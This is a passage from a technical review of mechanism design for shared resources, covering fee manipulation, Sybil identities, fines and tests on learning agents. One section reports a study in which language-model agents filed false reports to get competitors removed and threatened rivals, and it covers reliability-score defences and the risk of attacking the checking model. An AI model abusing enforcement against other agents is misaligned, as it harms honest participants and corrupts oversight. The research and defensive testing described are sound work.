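Ethereum's base fee is more exposed, because a few large operators create many of the blocks. Users can add tips, which go to whoever creates the block. Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023), in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, model an operator that leaves one block empty, which lowers the base fee by an eighth. If it also creates the next block, it fills that block to the target and collects most of the saving as larger tips. The attack pays if the operator's share of block creation exceeds

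tip/(φ × base fee + (1 − α) × tip),

where φ is the step size and α is the part of the normal tip that users keep as their reward for going along. With tips at 4% of the base fee and α at one half, an operator needs a 28% share at Ethereum's step size of 1/8. It would need 48% at 1/16 and only 15% at 1/4. One operator already held more than 30% when the paper appeared.

Earlier proofs that block creators have no reason to deviate assumed that creators care only about the current block. Azouvi and colleagues also found that smaller operators may sometimes join the attack without any agreement, because they also profit from keeping the fee low. The paper calculates its result for steady demand and cooperative users, and does not document an actual attack.

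### Making false reports expensive

Agents can also mislead a designer who asks how much they value the resource. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives one item per round, such as processor time, to one of several agents or to nobody. Each agent has a private value for the item, between 0 and 1, and may report it falsely. Serving an agent uses part of one or more budgets, which must last T rounds.

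The usual method keeps a shadow price for each budget. Each round, it gives the item to the agent whose reported value most exceeds the cost of serving that agent at those prices, then updates the prices. A false report can therefore win an agent the item now and also change later prices. For example, an agent that lets others have the item may lower the price on its own budget in the next round. Ordinary auction payments address only the immediate gain.

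Dai and colleagues add three things to the usual method:

- **Adjusted payments.** The winner pays the cost of serving it plus the runner-up's reported surplus over cost. If A reports 0.9 at a cost of 0.3 and B reports 0.7 at a cost of 0.2, A wins and pays 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. As under VCG, an agent that cares only about the current round does best by telling the truth.
- **Epochs.** The planner holds prices constant for a block of rounds, so a false report cannot affect prices until the next block.
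- **Random exploration.** About once per epoch, the planner picks an agent at random and offers it the item at a random price between 0 and 1. The agent gets the item if its report is at least that price. An agent that exaggerates may have to pay more than the item is worth to it, and one that understates may miss a bargain.

With K agents and epochs of n rounds, an agent that misreports by an amount e loses at least e²/(2Kn) on average. It can gain at most δʳ/(1 − δ) from changing later prices, where δ is its discount factor and r is the number of rounds left in the epoch. Suppose there are ten agents, epochs last 1,000 rounds, and an agent considers misreporting by 0.1. At δ = 0.9, the bounds rule this out except in about the last 160 rounds of each epoch. At δ = 0.99, they would rule it out only with more than 1,900 rounds left, which is more than the whole epoch contains.

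The method therefore depends on agents being impatient. In the running example, suppose the designer holds the charge fixed for blocks of five rounds and updates it after each block from average use. A perfectly patient agent can cut its use by half a unit throughout one block and face a lower charge throughout the next. It gains as much per round as it did when the charge changed every round.

Dai and colleagues prove that when agents have a fixed discount factor below 1, there is an equilibrium in which reports are nearly truthful in most rounds. In the simpler version of the mechanism, the total benefit lost relative to the best allocation in hindsight grows roughly as T^(2/3). A second version predicts use by replaying past reports at candidate prices, which reduces the loss to roughly √T. No method can do much better when the planner starts without knowing how values are distributed,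 even if every agent is honest. The planner refuses any allocation that would exceed a budget, so total use stays within every budget even if agents lie.

The proof does not show that agents will find the truthful equilibrium, and it considers only one agent deviating at a time, so it does not rule out collusion. It also assumes that the planner can see what each allocation would use up, and that values are independent from round to round. An agent with a backlog of work would violate the independence assumption.

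The 2026 revision of the paper tests the simpler version on Q-learning agents with small neural networks. Each agent played a 1,000-round game 1,000 times, with δ = 0.9. Across five settings, the mechanism achieved 81–89% of the best possible benefit, while the better of two standard methods achieved 53–82%. In the setting with five agents and five budgets, the correlation between the rankings of true and reported values rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

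The standard methods charged nothing, however, so agents could exaggerate without paying for it. In one setting, with the other parts of the mechanism removed, payments alone achieved 92.6% of the best possible benefit. Adding epochs lowered this to 90.7%, and adding exploration lowered it to 89.3%. Reports became more truthful, and the planner chose the right agent for its current prices in 53.5% of rounds instead of 45.9%. Still, a designer with a short horizon may do better with payments alone. The predictive version raised the benefit in three of the four settings tested, but each price update took 31 to 173 milliseconds instead of about one.

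### One agent with several names

Suppose each registered agent may use 10 units free and pays a high charge for more. An agent that registers twice can use 20 units free, which raises its benefit from 150 to 200. If all ten agents do this, total use reaches 200 units without any agent breaking a rule.

Schedules that rise with use have the same weakness. If each identity is charged x²/2 for x units, an honest agent uses 10 units and keeps 100 after the charge. Splitting the work equally between two identities halves the charge for the same total use, so the agent raises its use to 13.3 units and keeps 133. With four identities, it uses 16 units and keeps 160.

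A uniform charge gives an agent no reason to split, because the charge for 10 units is 100 under any number of names. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) similarly finds that dividing a reward among computers in proportion to the power they contribute encourages neither splitting nor merging. Dividing it in proportion to the square root of power encourages splitting, since 4 units of power count as 2 under one name but as about 2.8 when split evenly between two. Dividing it in proportion to the square of power encourages merging. Volume discounts on a charge would likewise encourage agents to pool their use under one name.

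The uniform charge loses this advantage if the designer refunds the revenue per identity. Suppose again that each identity's payment is shared equally among all the others. An agent that registers a second identity then collects two shares of everyone else's payments and gets back some of its own, which raises its payoff from 150 to about 240. The designer therefore has to base refunds on something that an agent cannot multiply by registering again.

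Some auctions resist false identities better than others. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, for the sale of one item, only the second-price auction meets a set of conditions that include treating bidders alike, never withholding the item, and giving bidders no reason to lie or add fake bidders. VCG extends that auction to several items, but adding fake bidders can become profitable when an agent needs items together.

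For example, A values a pair of machines at 10, B values the pair at 8, and neither has any use for one machine. If both are honest, A wins. If B poses as two bidders who each want one machine and value it at 8, the fake bidders win. Each pays 10 − 8 = 2, so B gets the pair for 4.

Making a mechanism safe against false identities can also remove nearly all of the value it guarantees to participants. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) studies how to divide a resource among people who may value different parts of it. Any method that rewards both honesty and using a single name can guarantee each of n participants at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of what the whole is worth to them. For ten participants, that is 1/512, whereas an ordinary fair division guarantees a tenth.

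Identity checks are therefore hard to avoid if the designer wants quotas, rising charges or equal refunds. The checks have to establish who controls each agent and who receives the benefit, so that all of one owner's agents share one quota. Confirming that two agents run different software or use different accounts is not enough. The checks also have to link a new registration to the owner's old record, or escalating penalties will restart from zero. Finally, they have to detect owners who rent their names to others, which is difficult when each name is genuine.

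A registration fee is a cruder alternative. Under the free quota of 10 units, a second identity is worth 50 a round, so the fee would have to exceed 50 per identity per round. Honest agents would also pay it and lose a third of their benefit.

### Using enforcement against competitors

When a designer excludes one of the ten agents and shares out its units, each remaining agent's benefit rises by about 10.5 a round. This gives every agent a reason to get the others excluded.

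In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether language-model agents would act on this kind of incentive in three simulated environments, each run for 15 rounds. Agents could report one another for breaking written rules, and agents removed by the system earned nothing afterwards.

| Environment | Agents | What agents do each round | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Post an advertisement for an assigned product | Votes from 64 simulated users |
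| Chatbot competition | 16, 32 or 64 | Answer the same request as one opponent | 1 for winning the votes of five simulated users |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Take up to 100 fish each from a stock that starts at 3,000 | Fish caught, until the stock falls below 100 |

Half the agents in each run were "bad". In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments, but instructed them to follow the rules and did not suggest misusing reports. In three other versions, the researchers prompted them to win at all costs, and in two of these also encouraged them to use reports against competitors.

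At first, the system removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reported the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened competitors or asked other agents to report them. A second family of models showed the same pattern.

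In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting was also in the agents' own interest, because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish, whereas a marketer benefits from the removal of any competitor. Agents with the aggressive prompts accused others less selectively. Even when they were given no hint about misusing reports, their accusations removed most of the fishery's agents within three rounds.

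The researchers then had a small language model check reports before the system acted on them. One variant also removed any agent whose report failed the check. Two others gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + valid reports)/(3 + valid reports + penalty for false reports).

Each agent's reliability score starts at 2/3. The system checks an accused agent only when the combined reliability of those reporting it reaches 2/3, so an agent whose false reports have pushed its score below 2/3 can't trigger a check alone. In the simpler version, each false report adds 1 to the penalty, and an agent can keep its score at 2/3 indefinitely while a third of its reports are false. In the escalating version, the first false report adds 3, the second 6, and each later one 3 more than the last. One false report then takes 6 valid reports to offset, and three take 36. Out of 300 reports,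 an agent can file 100 false ones and keep its score at 2/3 under the simpler version, but only 9 under the escalating one.

The table gives the researchers' scores for how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Lowest of all 12 settings |
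|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score with escalation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalation ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Removing false reporters worked better against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. The exact figures are uncertain. In the marketing environment, the escalating version scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four.

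Checking reports also takes computation. The escalating version used 0.63 to 1.71 times as much computation on checks as checking every report did, and used less in 8 of the 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified, that they divide agents into good and bad, and that a capable adversary could attack the checking model. Their mathematical analysis covers one agent with a fixed strategy and leaves out coordinated or adaptive attacks.

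Escalation has another drawback, which does not show up in only 15 rounds. Under the formula, even an honest agent eventually loses its reliability if it makes occasional mistakes. If one in 20 of its reports is wrong, its score falls permanently below 2/3 after about 107 reports. A long-running system would have to let old mistakes expire, as with graduated sanctions, and would then have to accept some deliberate false reports.

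### A test with an exploiting agent

Before relying on a penalty, a designer can test it against an exploiter, an agent whose only aim is to profit from the penalty. The designer first runs the system with ordinary agents and records each agent's payoff and total use. The designer then replaces one of them with the exploiter and keeps the others' behaviour fixed, so that any change comes from the exploiter.

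The exploiter should know the penalty rule and have access to everything a real agent could use, including reports, messages and new registrations. If it is a reinforcement learner, the designer trains it on its payoff after penalties over the whole run, with a discount factor close to 1. If it is a language model, the designer can prompt it to look for weaknesses or fine-tune it. Trying both methods makes sense because Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned and prompted agents abused reports in different ways, and the best defence against one type was often not the best against the other.

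The designer measures how much more the exploiter earns than the agent it replaced, and how much overuse it causes. Overuse is the cumulative excess for a budget, and how often and by how much total use exceeds the limit for a capacity. An exploiter can raise one of these results without affecting the other. For example, the patient agent in the running example gains about 0.5 a round and causes no overuse.

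If no agent could gain more than some small amount ε by changing its strategy, the ordinary agents' behaviour would be an approximate Nash equilibrium. But the test measures only the gain that this particular exploiter finds, which is a lower bound on the largest possible gain. The designer can check the exploiter's ability on a problem with a known answer, such as the running example, where it should learn to use about 9.1 units a round. If it does not, its failure to exploit the real system is only weak evidence that the system cannot be exploited.

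Small gains also take a long time to measure. If payoffs vary independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 5, measuring a gain of 0.5 to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 5,000 rounds with the exploiter and 5,000 without it.

The designer should then give the exploiter control of several agents. In the two-round example, a test with one exploiter would reveal a gain of 0.125 but not the 16.7 that each of ten colluders can gain. Finally, the designer should let the other agents resume learning, since some may copy the exploit, as Azouvi and colleagues' smaller operators would.

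## Tests on trained networks and language models

Most proofs in earlier sections cover agents that follow a stated rule, such as best response or Hedge, so a designer has to check whether trained neural networks behave as the theory predicts.

During training, a penalty lowers the reward, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights to earn more. Once the weights are fixed, a penalty changes what the network does only if the network can observe it or its effects. Suppose a developer trains the ten agents in the running example at a charge of 8, so that each learns to use 12 units, then fixes their weights and gives them no information about the charge. Together they use 120 units whatever the designer charges, and the price update keeps raising the charge indefinitely.

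### Fines for false bids in an electricity market

VCG payments make truthful reporting an agent's best strategy only if the designer finds the allocation with the highest total value. Finding that allocation can take too much computation in a large market, so designers may use a faster method that guarantees only a share α of the maximum. An agent may then gain by lying, because a false report can produce an allocation the agent prefers.

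Shao and Shimizu (2025), in *Truthful Double Auctions under Approximate VCG*, propose fining false reports in the round they occur. They derive a fine that should be large enough:

fine > (1 − α) × M/d,

where M is the most that any one agent can add to the total value and d is the detection probability. If M is 10, α is 0.9 and detection is certain, any fine above 1 should work. At d = 0.2, the fine has to exceed 5, for the same reason that Becker's fines grow as detection becomes rarer.

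Under VCG, an agent's payoff rises one for one with everyone's total value, so an agent whose lie raises that total gains the full increase. This gain can be as much as (1 − α) times the maximum total, but the proof mistakenly uses one agent's contribution in place of the total. Suppose ten agents trade in five pairs and each pair's trade is worth 10. Removing an agent lowers the total by 10, so M is 10 and the formula gives a fine of 1 at α = 0.9. But the maximum total is 50, and a lie that raises the total from 45 to 50 gains the liar 5. In a large market, the fine needed to deter lying could be many times what the formula gives.

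Shao and Shimizu tested the formula on 6 to 12 simulated households that generate, store and trade electricity. Each household was a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much behaviour can change in each update. In each of 24 time slots, a household bid a price and a quantity. It paid the fine if its price differed from the true value of its next unit by more than a set tolerance.

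At half the baseline fine, fewer than 70% of bids were truthful for several of the discount factors tested. At twice the baseline, more than 90% were truthful. The researchers then looked for the smallest fine that kept over 90% of bids truthful and the loss of total value below 10%. This fine was typically three to four times the baseline at α of about 0.5, and often below the baseline at 0.9. The networks' behavior roughly matched the formula, which predicts a fivefold drop between those two values of α.

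This agreement is only about proportions. Shao and Shimizu give neither the baseline fine nor a value for M, so their results can't show whether the networks became honest at the predicted fine or at several times that amount. The simulator also had access to every household's true values and detected every false price, so the experiments didn't test the effect of imperfect detection.

Some results depended on the discount factor and the amount of exploration, which the formula leaves out. In theory, an immediate fine works at any discount factor, but networks with higher discount factors learned to bid honestly sooner. Networks that explored too little settled on false bids because they didn't try honest bids often enough to learn that the fine made honesty the best choice.

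The fine influenced the networks' behaviour during training. In the search for the smallest fine, the researchers measured behaviour after fixing the networks' weights. The networks' inputs included the household's battery level and the last market price, but not the fine, so raising the fine at that stage would probably have changed nothing.

The study also fined misreporting rather than overuse, and the fine covered only the reported price, so a household could still misstate the quantity it wanted to trade. For a designer concerned with overuse, the study is mainly evidence that PPO agents respond to an immediate fine roughly in proportion to the incentive it has to offset.

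### When a heavier penalty made sharing worse

Aurora is a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. Its reward rises with the amount of data that gets through and falls with delay and lost packets. Its developers trained it alone on a link, so the training did not reward sharing.

For a university course project, Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, retrained it with an additional penalty. The penalty was λ for each unit by which a data flow exceeded its estimated fair share of the link. They then put the retrained version on a simulated link with an unmodified copy, which joined 50 steps later. They measured fairness with Jain's index,

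J = (Σ xᵢ)²/(N × Σ xᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the rate flow i achieves and N is the number of flows. With two flows, J is 1 when they share equally and 0.5 when one takes everything. The table gives averages over 50 simulated episodes, along with the division of the link that would produce each average index in a single episode.

| Penalty weight λ | Fairness index | Equivalent division | Retrained flow (Mbps) | Unmodified flow (Mbps) |
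|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified flows | 0.901 | 67 : 33 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 75 : 25 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.854 | 71 : 29 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.876 | 69 : 31 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5.0 | 0.638 | 88 : 12 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Fairness rose as λ went from 0.5 to 2 and then collapsed at 5, which Mbrice and Liu call over-penalization. They say the heavily penalized network may have learned to speed up while it was alone on the link, when exceeding a fair share carried no penalty, and then to keep the share it had taken once the other flow arrived.

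The study did not test this explanation. Starting both flows together would test it, because the advantage should then disappear if the explanation is right. Varying the 50-step head start, which the study lists among its limitations, would also help.

Chance is another possible explanation, because each setting had only one training run. The 50 episodes show how much one trained network's results vary, but not how much results would vary between networks trained with the same penalty. There is some reason to suspect that this variation is large, because a weak penalty for taking too much should not make a flow greedier, yet fairness at λ = 0.5, the weakest penalty, was well below that of two unmodified flows. Training the basic version took about 20 minutes on one machine, so five runs at each of the four penalty weights would have taken around seven hours.

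The penalty also had a weakness. The retrained flow estimated the link's capacity from its own sending rate, so it influenced the threshold above which it was penalized. At λ = 5, it may have learned to exploit this.

"Over-penalization" may be the wrong name. Aurora's reward is 10 for each unit of data rate. If the penalty uses the same units, λ = 5 cancels only half of the reward the flow gains by exceeding its fair share. By the rule for charges above a quota, a rate of 10 would be certain to remove the incentive, but the highest rate tested was well below that.

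Mbrice and Liu also tried raising Aurora's existing penalty for lost packets. Fairness was 0.820 at twice the original penalty, 0.873 at four times and 0.832 at eight times. They attribute this second decline to the same cause as the first, but the data rates suggest a different one. At λ = 5, the retrained flow took too much bandwidth, whereas with the heaviest loss penalty it took too little, getting 1.1 Mbps while its competitor got 2.4.

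Results against one kind of competitor did not carry over to another. An unmodified Aurora flow got 9.5 times as much of the link as a flow using CUBIC, a conventional method for controlling data rates. Retraining at λ = 2, the best setting against another Aurora flow, raised this ratio to 13, while the version with four times the original loss penalty lowered it to 5.2. Testing a penalty on one population therefore doesn't establish that it will restrain the same agents when they compete with a different kind.

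In all of these tests, the link's physical capacity capped the total rate. The penalties changed how the flows divided the link, while the combined rate of two Aurora flows stayed between 3.51 and 3.56 Mbps. The results therefore apply to fair sharing under a hard cap and don't show whether a penalty can replace the cap.

### Fines derived for rational agents

In both studies, the penalty acted through training. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) kept fines in force while simulated agents learned, and compared the fines that theory recommends with the best they could find by search.

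Four agents each harvest between 0 and 5 units. An agent that harvests h receives

h − 0.8a − 0.05a²,

where a is the group's average harvest. Selfish agents all harvest 5 and get −0.25 each. If they all harvested 2, they would get 0.2 each, the highest equal payoff available.

The agents are much simpler than neural networks. Each agent tracks its average earnings from each harvest level. At first it explores in every round, choosing levels with better averages more often. The chance of exploring then falls to about 37% after 2,000 rounds and 8% after 5,000. When the agent isn't exploring, it picks the level with the best average. In most versions, the result of one choice also partly updates the averages for neighbouring levels, a feature called similarity.

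A planner searched for the fines that gave the agents the highest total payoff. It started from random fines, made small changes, simulated how the agents would respond, and kept the fines that worked best. The table compares the fines it found with those derived for rational agents who occasionally choose a level at random. The last column shows how much of the loss from selfish behaviour each set of fines recovered.

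| Source of the fines | Fine for harvesting 3 | Fine for 4 | Fine for 5 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, tested on agents with similarity | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 15.2% |
| Search, agents without similarity | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91.3% |
| Search, agents with similarity | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 | 91.5% |
| Vote among agents with similarity | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81.1% |

The theoretical fines did so badly largely because they leave no margin. If the other three agents harvest 2, an agent that raises its harvest from 2 to 5 gains 2.22, which is exactly the fine. The gain also equals the fine at harvests of 3 and 4. The planner wants the fines as small as possible because in this version they are lost to the group, and rational agents are assumed to comply when they are indifferent. For a learner, all four harvest levels earn about the same, so it has little reason to settle on the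 lowest.

Zosh and colleagues add that rational agents in the model make mistakes at random, while learners explore more where payoffs are higher. A larger fine therefore also reduces harmful experiments. They did not test the theoretical fines with a small margin added, so the margin learners need is unknown. For harvests of 3 and 4, the search produced fines that averaged roughly a quarter above the theoretical ones. A designer who followed the earlier advice to set the penalty for exceeding the quota higher than the minimum would probably have avoided most of the failure.

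A large margin close to the limit can also discourage permitted actions. When the researchers returned the fines to the group, so that harsher fines didn't reduce its total reward, the planner fined harvests of 4 and 5 at or near the maximum of 10, but fined a harvest of 3 only 0.8. A fine of 10 for harvesting 3 might have made agents with similarity less willing to harvest 2, the planner's target. In runs without similarity, the fine for 3 also rose to near 10. Many neural networks generalize between similar actions, so a steep penalty that starts right at the quota could cause the same problem.

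The study tested whether Ostrom's graduated sanctions would emerge without being built in. They nearly did in one case, where the planner did not return the fines and the agents had similarity, with a small fine for harvesting 3 and a very large one for harvesting 5. This is weak support for graduation, because a very different set of fines did equally well for agents without similarity, and the planner may have had little reason to prefer one large fine for harvesting 5 over another. The fines also varied only with the size of an offence. The study did not test heavier penalties for repeat offenders, because the agents had no records.

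Graduated sanctions did not emerge when the agents voted. Two parties each proposed a set of fines, the agents voted for the set they expected to leave them better off, and the losing party revised its proposal. The winning policy fined a harvest of 3 more than a harvest of 4, and charged 2.7 for harvesting only 1 unit. It still brought most agents to a harvest of 2. The winning party had no reason to improve its policy once its rival could not beat it, so the excessive fines stayed.

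### From simulated players to people

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to manage a shared pool and tested it with human players. In each round, four players received only what the network allocated to them, and each chose how much to return and how much to keep. Returned units grew by 40%, up to a maximum pool of 200. If the network hands out a full pool, players have to return about 71% of it to refill the pool.

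The manager penalized players by giving them less, or nothing, in later rounds. The penalty therefore applied during play, and the players could see it and respond.

The researchers first recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. They used these simulated players to train the manager, whose reward was the total amount players kept. In the first experiment with people, 160 groups of four played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four managers.

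Under equal division, players could keep everything and still receive the same share next time, and only 5% of groups sustained the pool to the end. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60% of pools survived, but a player who returned nothing was permanently excluded. Every group under this rule ended with at least one of its four players receiving nothing. An even mixture of the two rules sustained 30% of pools.

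The trained manager sustained 65%, and in 55% of those games all four players were still active. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule. They also shared it more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.)

When players returned too little, the trained manager typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full, which is the reverse of Cao and colleagues' advice to punish while the resource is plentiful. The difference probably comes from the form of the penalty. In Cao and colleagues' model, a fine protects the resource only by changing behaviour. When this manager withholds an allocation, it stays in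 the pool, so excluding a player during a shortage saves units immediately, even if the player learns nothing from it.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the network. It gives weight w to an equal division and 1 − w to a proportional one, where

w = (pool/200)²².

The equal division gets about a third of the weight at 190 units, a tenth at 180, and almost none at 150. In the second experiment, players kept about as much under this rule as under the network, and the amounts were more equal. Players later kept slightly more in total under a retrained network than under the rule, but again with more inequality.

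Players said the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the rule worked but gave only the network's objective.

The last experiment is the most useful for judging a penalty on agents that keep learning. Eighty new groups played three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each, under either the retrained network or the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, the amount players kept rose under the network and fell under the proportional rule. If players had been finding ways to exploit the network, its results should have worsened. But a software agent would play far more than three short games, and a company running thousands of requests would have more to gain from an exploit than these players did.

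The simulated players also predicted how people would behave under the simple rule, although none of the games used to train them included it. This is good evidence for testing a penalty on simulated players before trying it on the real population. The simulation worked here because Koster and colleagues had recordings of many people playing the same game. All the participants came from the UK and the US. The manager decided how much to release each round, so the experiment tested whether players would return resources to the pool. It did not test whether a penalty could stop them from taking too much.

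### Longer runs on larger networks

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to 50 simulated individuals, each linked to about four others. Every individual shares a pool with its neighbours, so the pools overlap. Cooperators contribute resources to the pools, which grow by up to half, and a trained planner divides the resulting resources. An individual without enough resources cannot cooperate, even if it would gain by doing so.

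Only the planner is a trained network. Each individual compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and sometimes copies what the neighbour does. If the neighbour's payoff was 1 higher, the chance of copying is 73%.

Equal division again drove cooperation to almost zero. Proportional division kept about half the population cooperating, with a high Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The planner brought cooperation close to 100% and the Gini coefficient down to about 0.3 in a 200-step test on networks where a few individuals have many links.

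The researchers then ran the same planner for 20,000 steps on new networks. On two of the four network types, cooperation rose and then declined, while inequality increased sharply. The planner had trained on episodes of 200 steps, so a test of the same length could not have revealed the problem.

A simpler rule, which the researchers fitted to the planner's choices, held up better. It combines sharing each pool equally, sharing it proportionally and leaving resources with the individual at its centre. The mixture depends on how rich the local group is and how many links the central individual has. This rule sustained cooperation on all four types of network for the full 20,000 steps. A version that ignored the number of links worked only on networks where everyone had the same number of links.

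The planner also needed a lot of help to learn. None of eight training runs succeeded without guidance, and none succeeded when the planner imitated only the equal and proportional rules. When the examples also included an adapted form of Koster and colleagues' simple rule, seven out of eight succeeded. Oin and colleagues withdrew the pressure to imitate halfway through training, so the planner did not merely copy the rule. But it depended heavily on a rule people had already worked out, which is a caution for designers who hope that reinforcement learning will find a good penalty from scratch.

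### Language models

Experiments with language models have mostly tested institutions, such as voting and reporting, and have rarely compared the size of a penalty with a calculated threshold. When GovSim appeared in 2024, most of the models tested exhausted the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are now several generations old. Silverio later found that numerical instructions produced much of an apparent improvement, which also makes it hard to treat GovSim's survival rates as evidence about incentives.

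In the restitution experiment, the researchers applied enforcement while the models were in use, but they did not vary the detection probability to find the point at which restitution stops deterring. Two of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, already have successors. A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, given how differently Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned and prompted agents behaved.

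The running example would make a more direct test. The designer gives a model the benefit formula and a charge of p per unit, and asks how much it will use. A model that maximizes its payoff should answer 20 − p. At a charge of 10, that answer is 10 units, which is also an equal share of 100, so testing only that charge would not show which rule the model follows. At charges of 4 and 13, a payoff maximizer uses 16 and 7 units, while a model that takes an equal share still uses 10.

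A lump fine can also distinguish payoff maximizing from rule following. If the fine for exceeding a quota of 10 is 40, a model that maximizes its payoff pays the fine and uses 20 units, while a model that obeys the quota because it is a rule stays at 10. This obedience is welcome, but the fine did not produce it, so a larger fine may not restore it if a new prompt or further training removes it.

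The designer should repeat the test over many rounds and with the instructions reworded. A model may respond correctly to a charge it has just read about, then give more weight to its own earlier choices as the record of past rounds grows. It may also make arithmetic mistakes unrelated to its tendency to comply. Asking it to calculate its payoff at several levels of resource use before it chooses would show which kind of failure has occurred.

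### Testing a changing charge

None of these experiments studies trained networks that keep learning under a charge that rises after overuse and falls after underuse. Koster and colleagues come closest, because their manager responded to the pool in every round and people adapted to the manager. However, they did not measure a response curve or compare their results with a condition for stability.

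Agents that average their past payoffs, like those in Zosh and colleagues' model, would respond slowly to such a charge, as Hedge learners do. If a designer kept raising the charge because use had not yet fallen, it would end up far larger than necessary.

To test the slope condition, a designer could train ten networks on the running example with the current charge among their inputs, fix their weights, and measure total use at charges close to 10. If the measured slope is 10 and the networks respond at once, the charge should settle when β is below 0.2. Each deviation from the limit should be on the opposite side from the last, and 0.8 times its size at β = 0.18 or 1.2 times its size at β = 0.22. If total use starts at 110, it should be about 101 ten rounds later in the first case and 162 in the second, a difference large enough to detect with an imprecise meter.

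The designer would then let the networks continue training while the charge changes, and repeat the measurement at intervals. If the slope stays near 10 but the charge stops settling at 0.18, the networks are probably reacting to past charges or anticipating future ones. If the slope has risen, a smaller step may be enough. The designer would need several training runs, since one set of networks might respond unusually.

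Population size needs separate testing. The experiments described here with trained networks or people had 2 to 12 agents sharing a resource, and Ye and Steinhardt's largest runs with language models had 64. The largest safe step shrinks as the number of agents grows. A step size of 0.05 settles smoothly with ten agents like those in the running example, but it would be 25 times too large for a thousand. Dividing the step by the number of agents corrects for this only if each agent responds as it did in the small test. Many copies of one model could all react to the same charge in the same round, which a trial with ten varied agents would not show.
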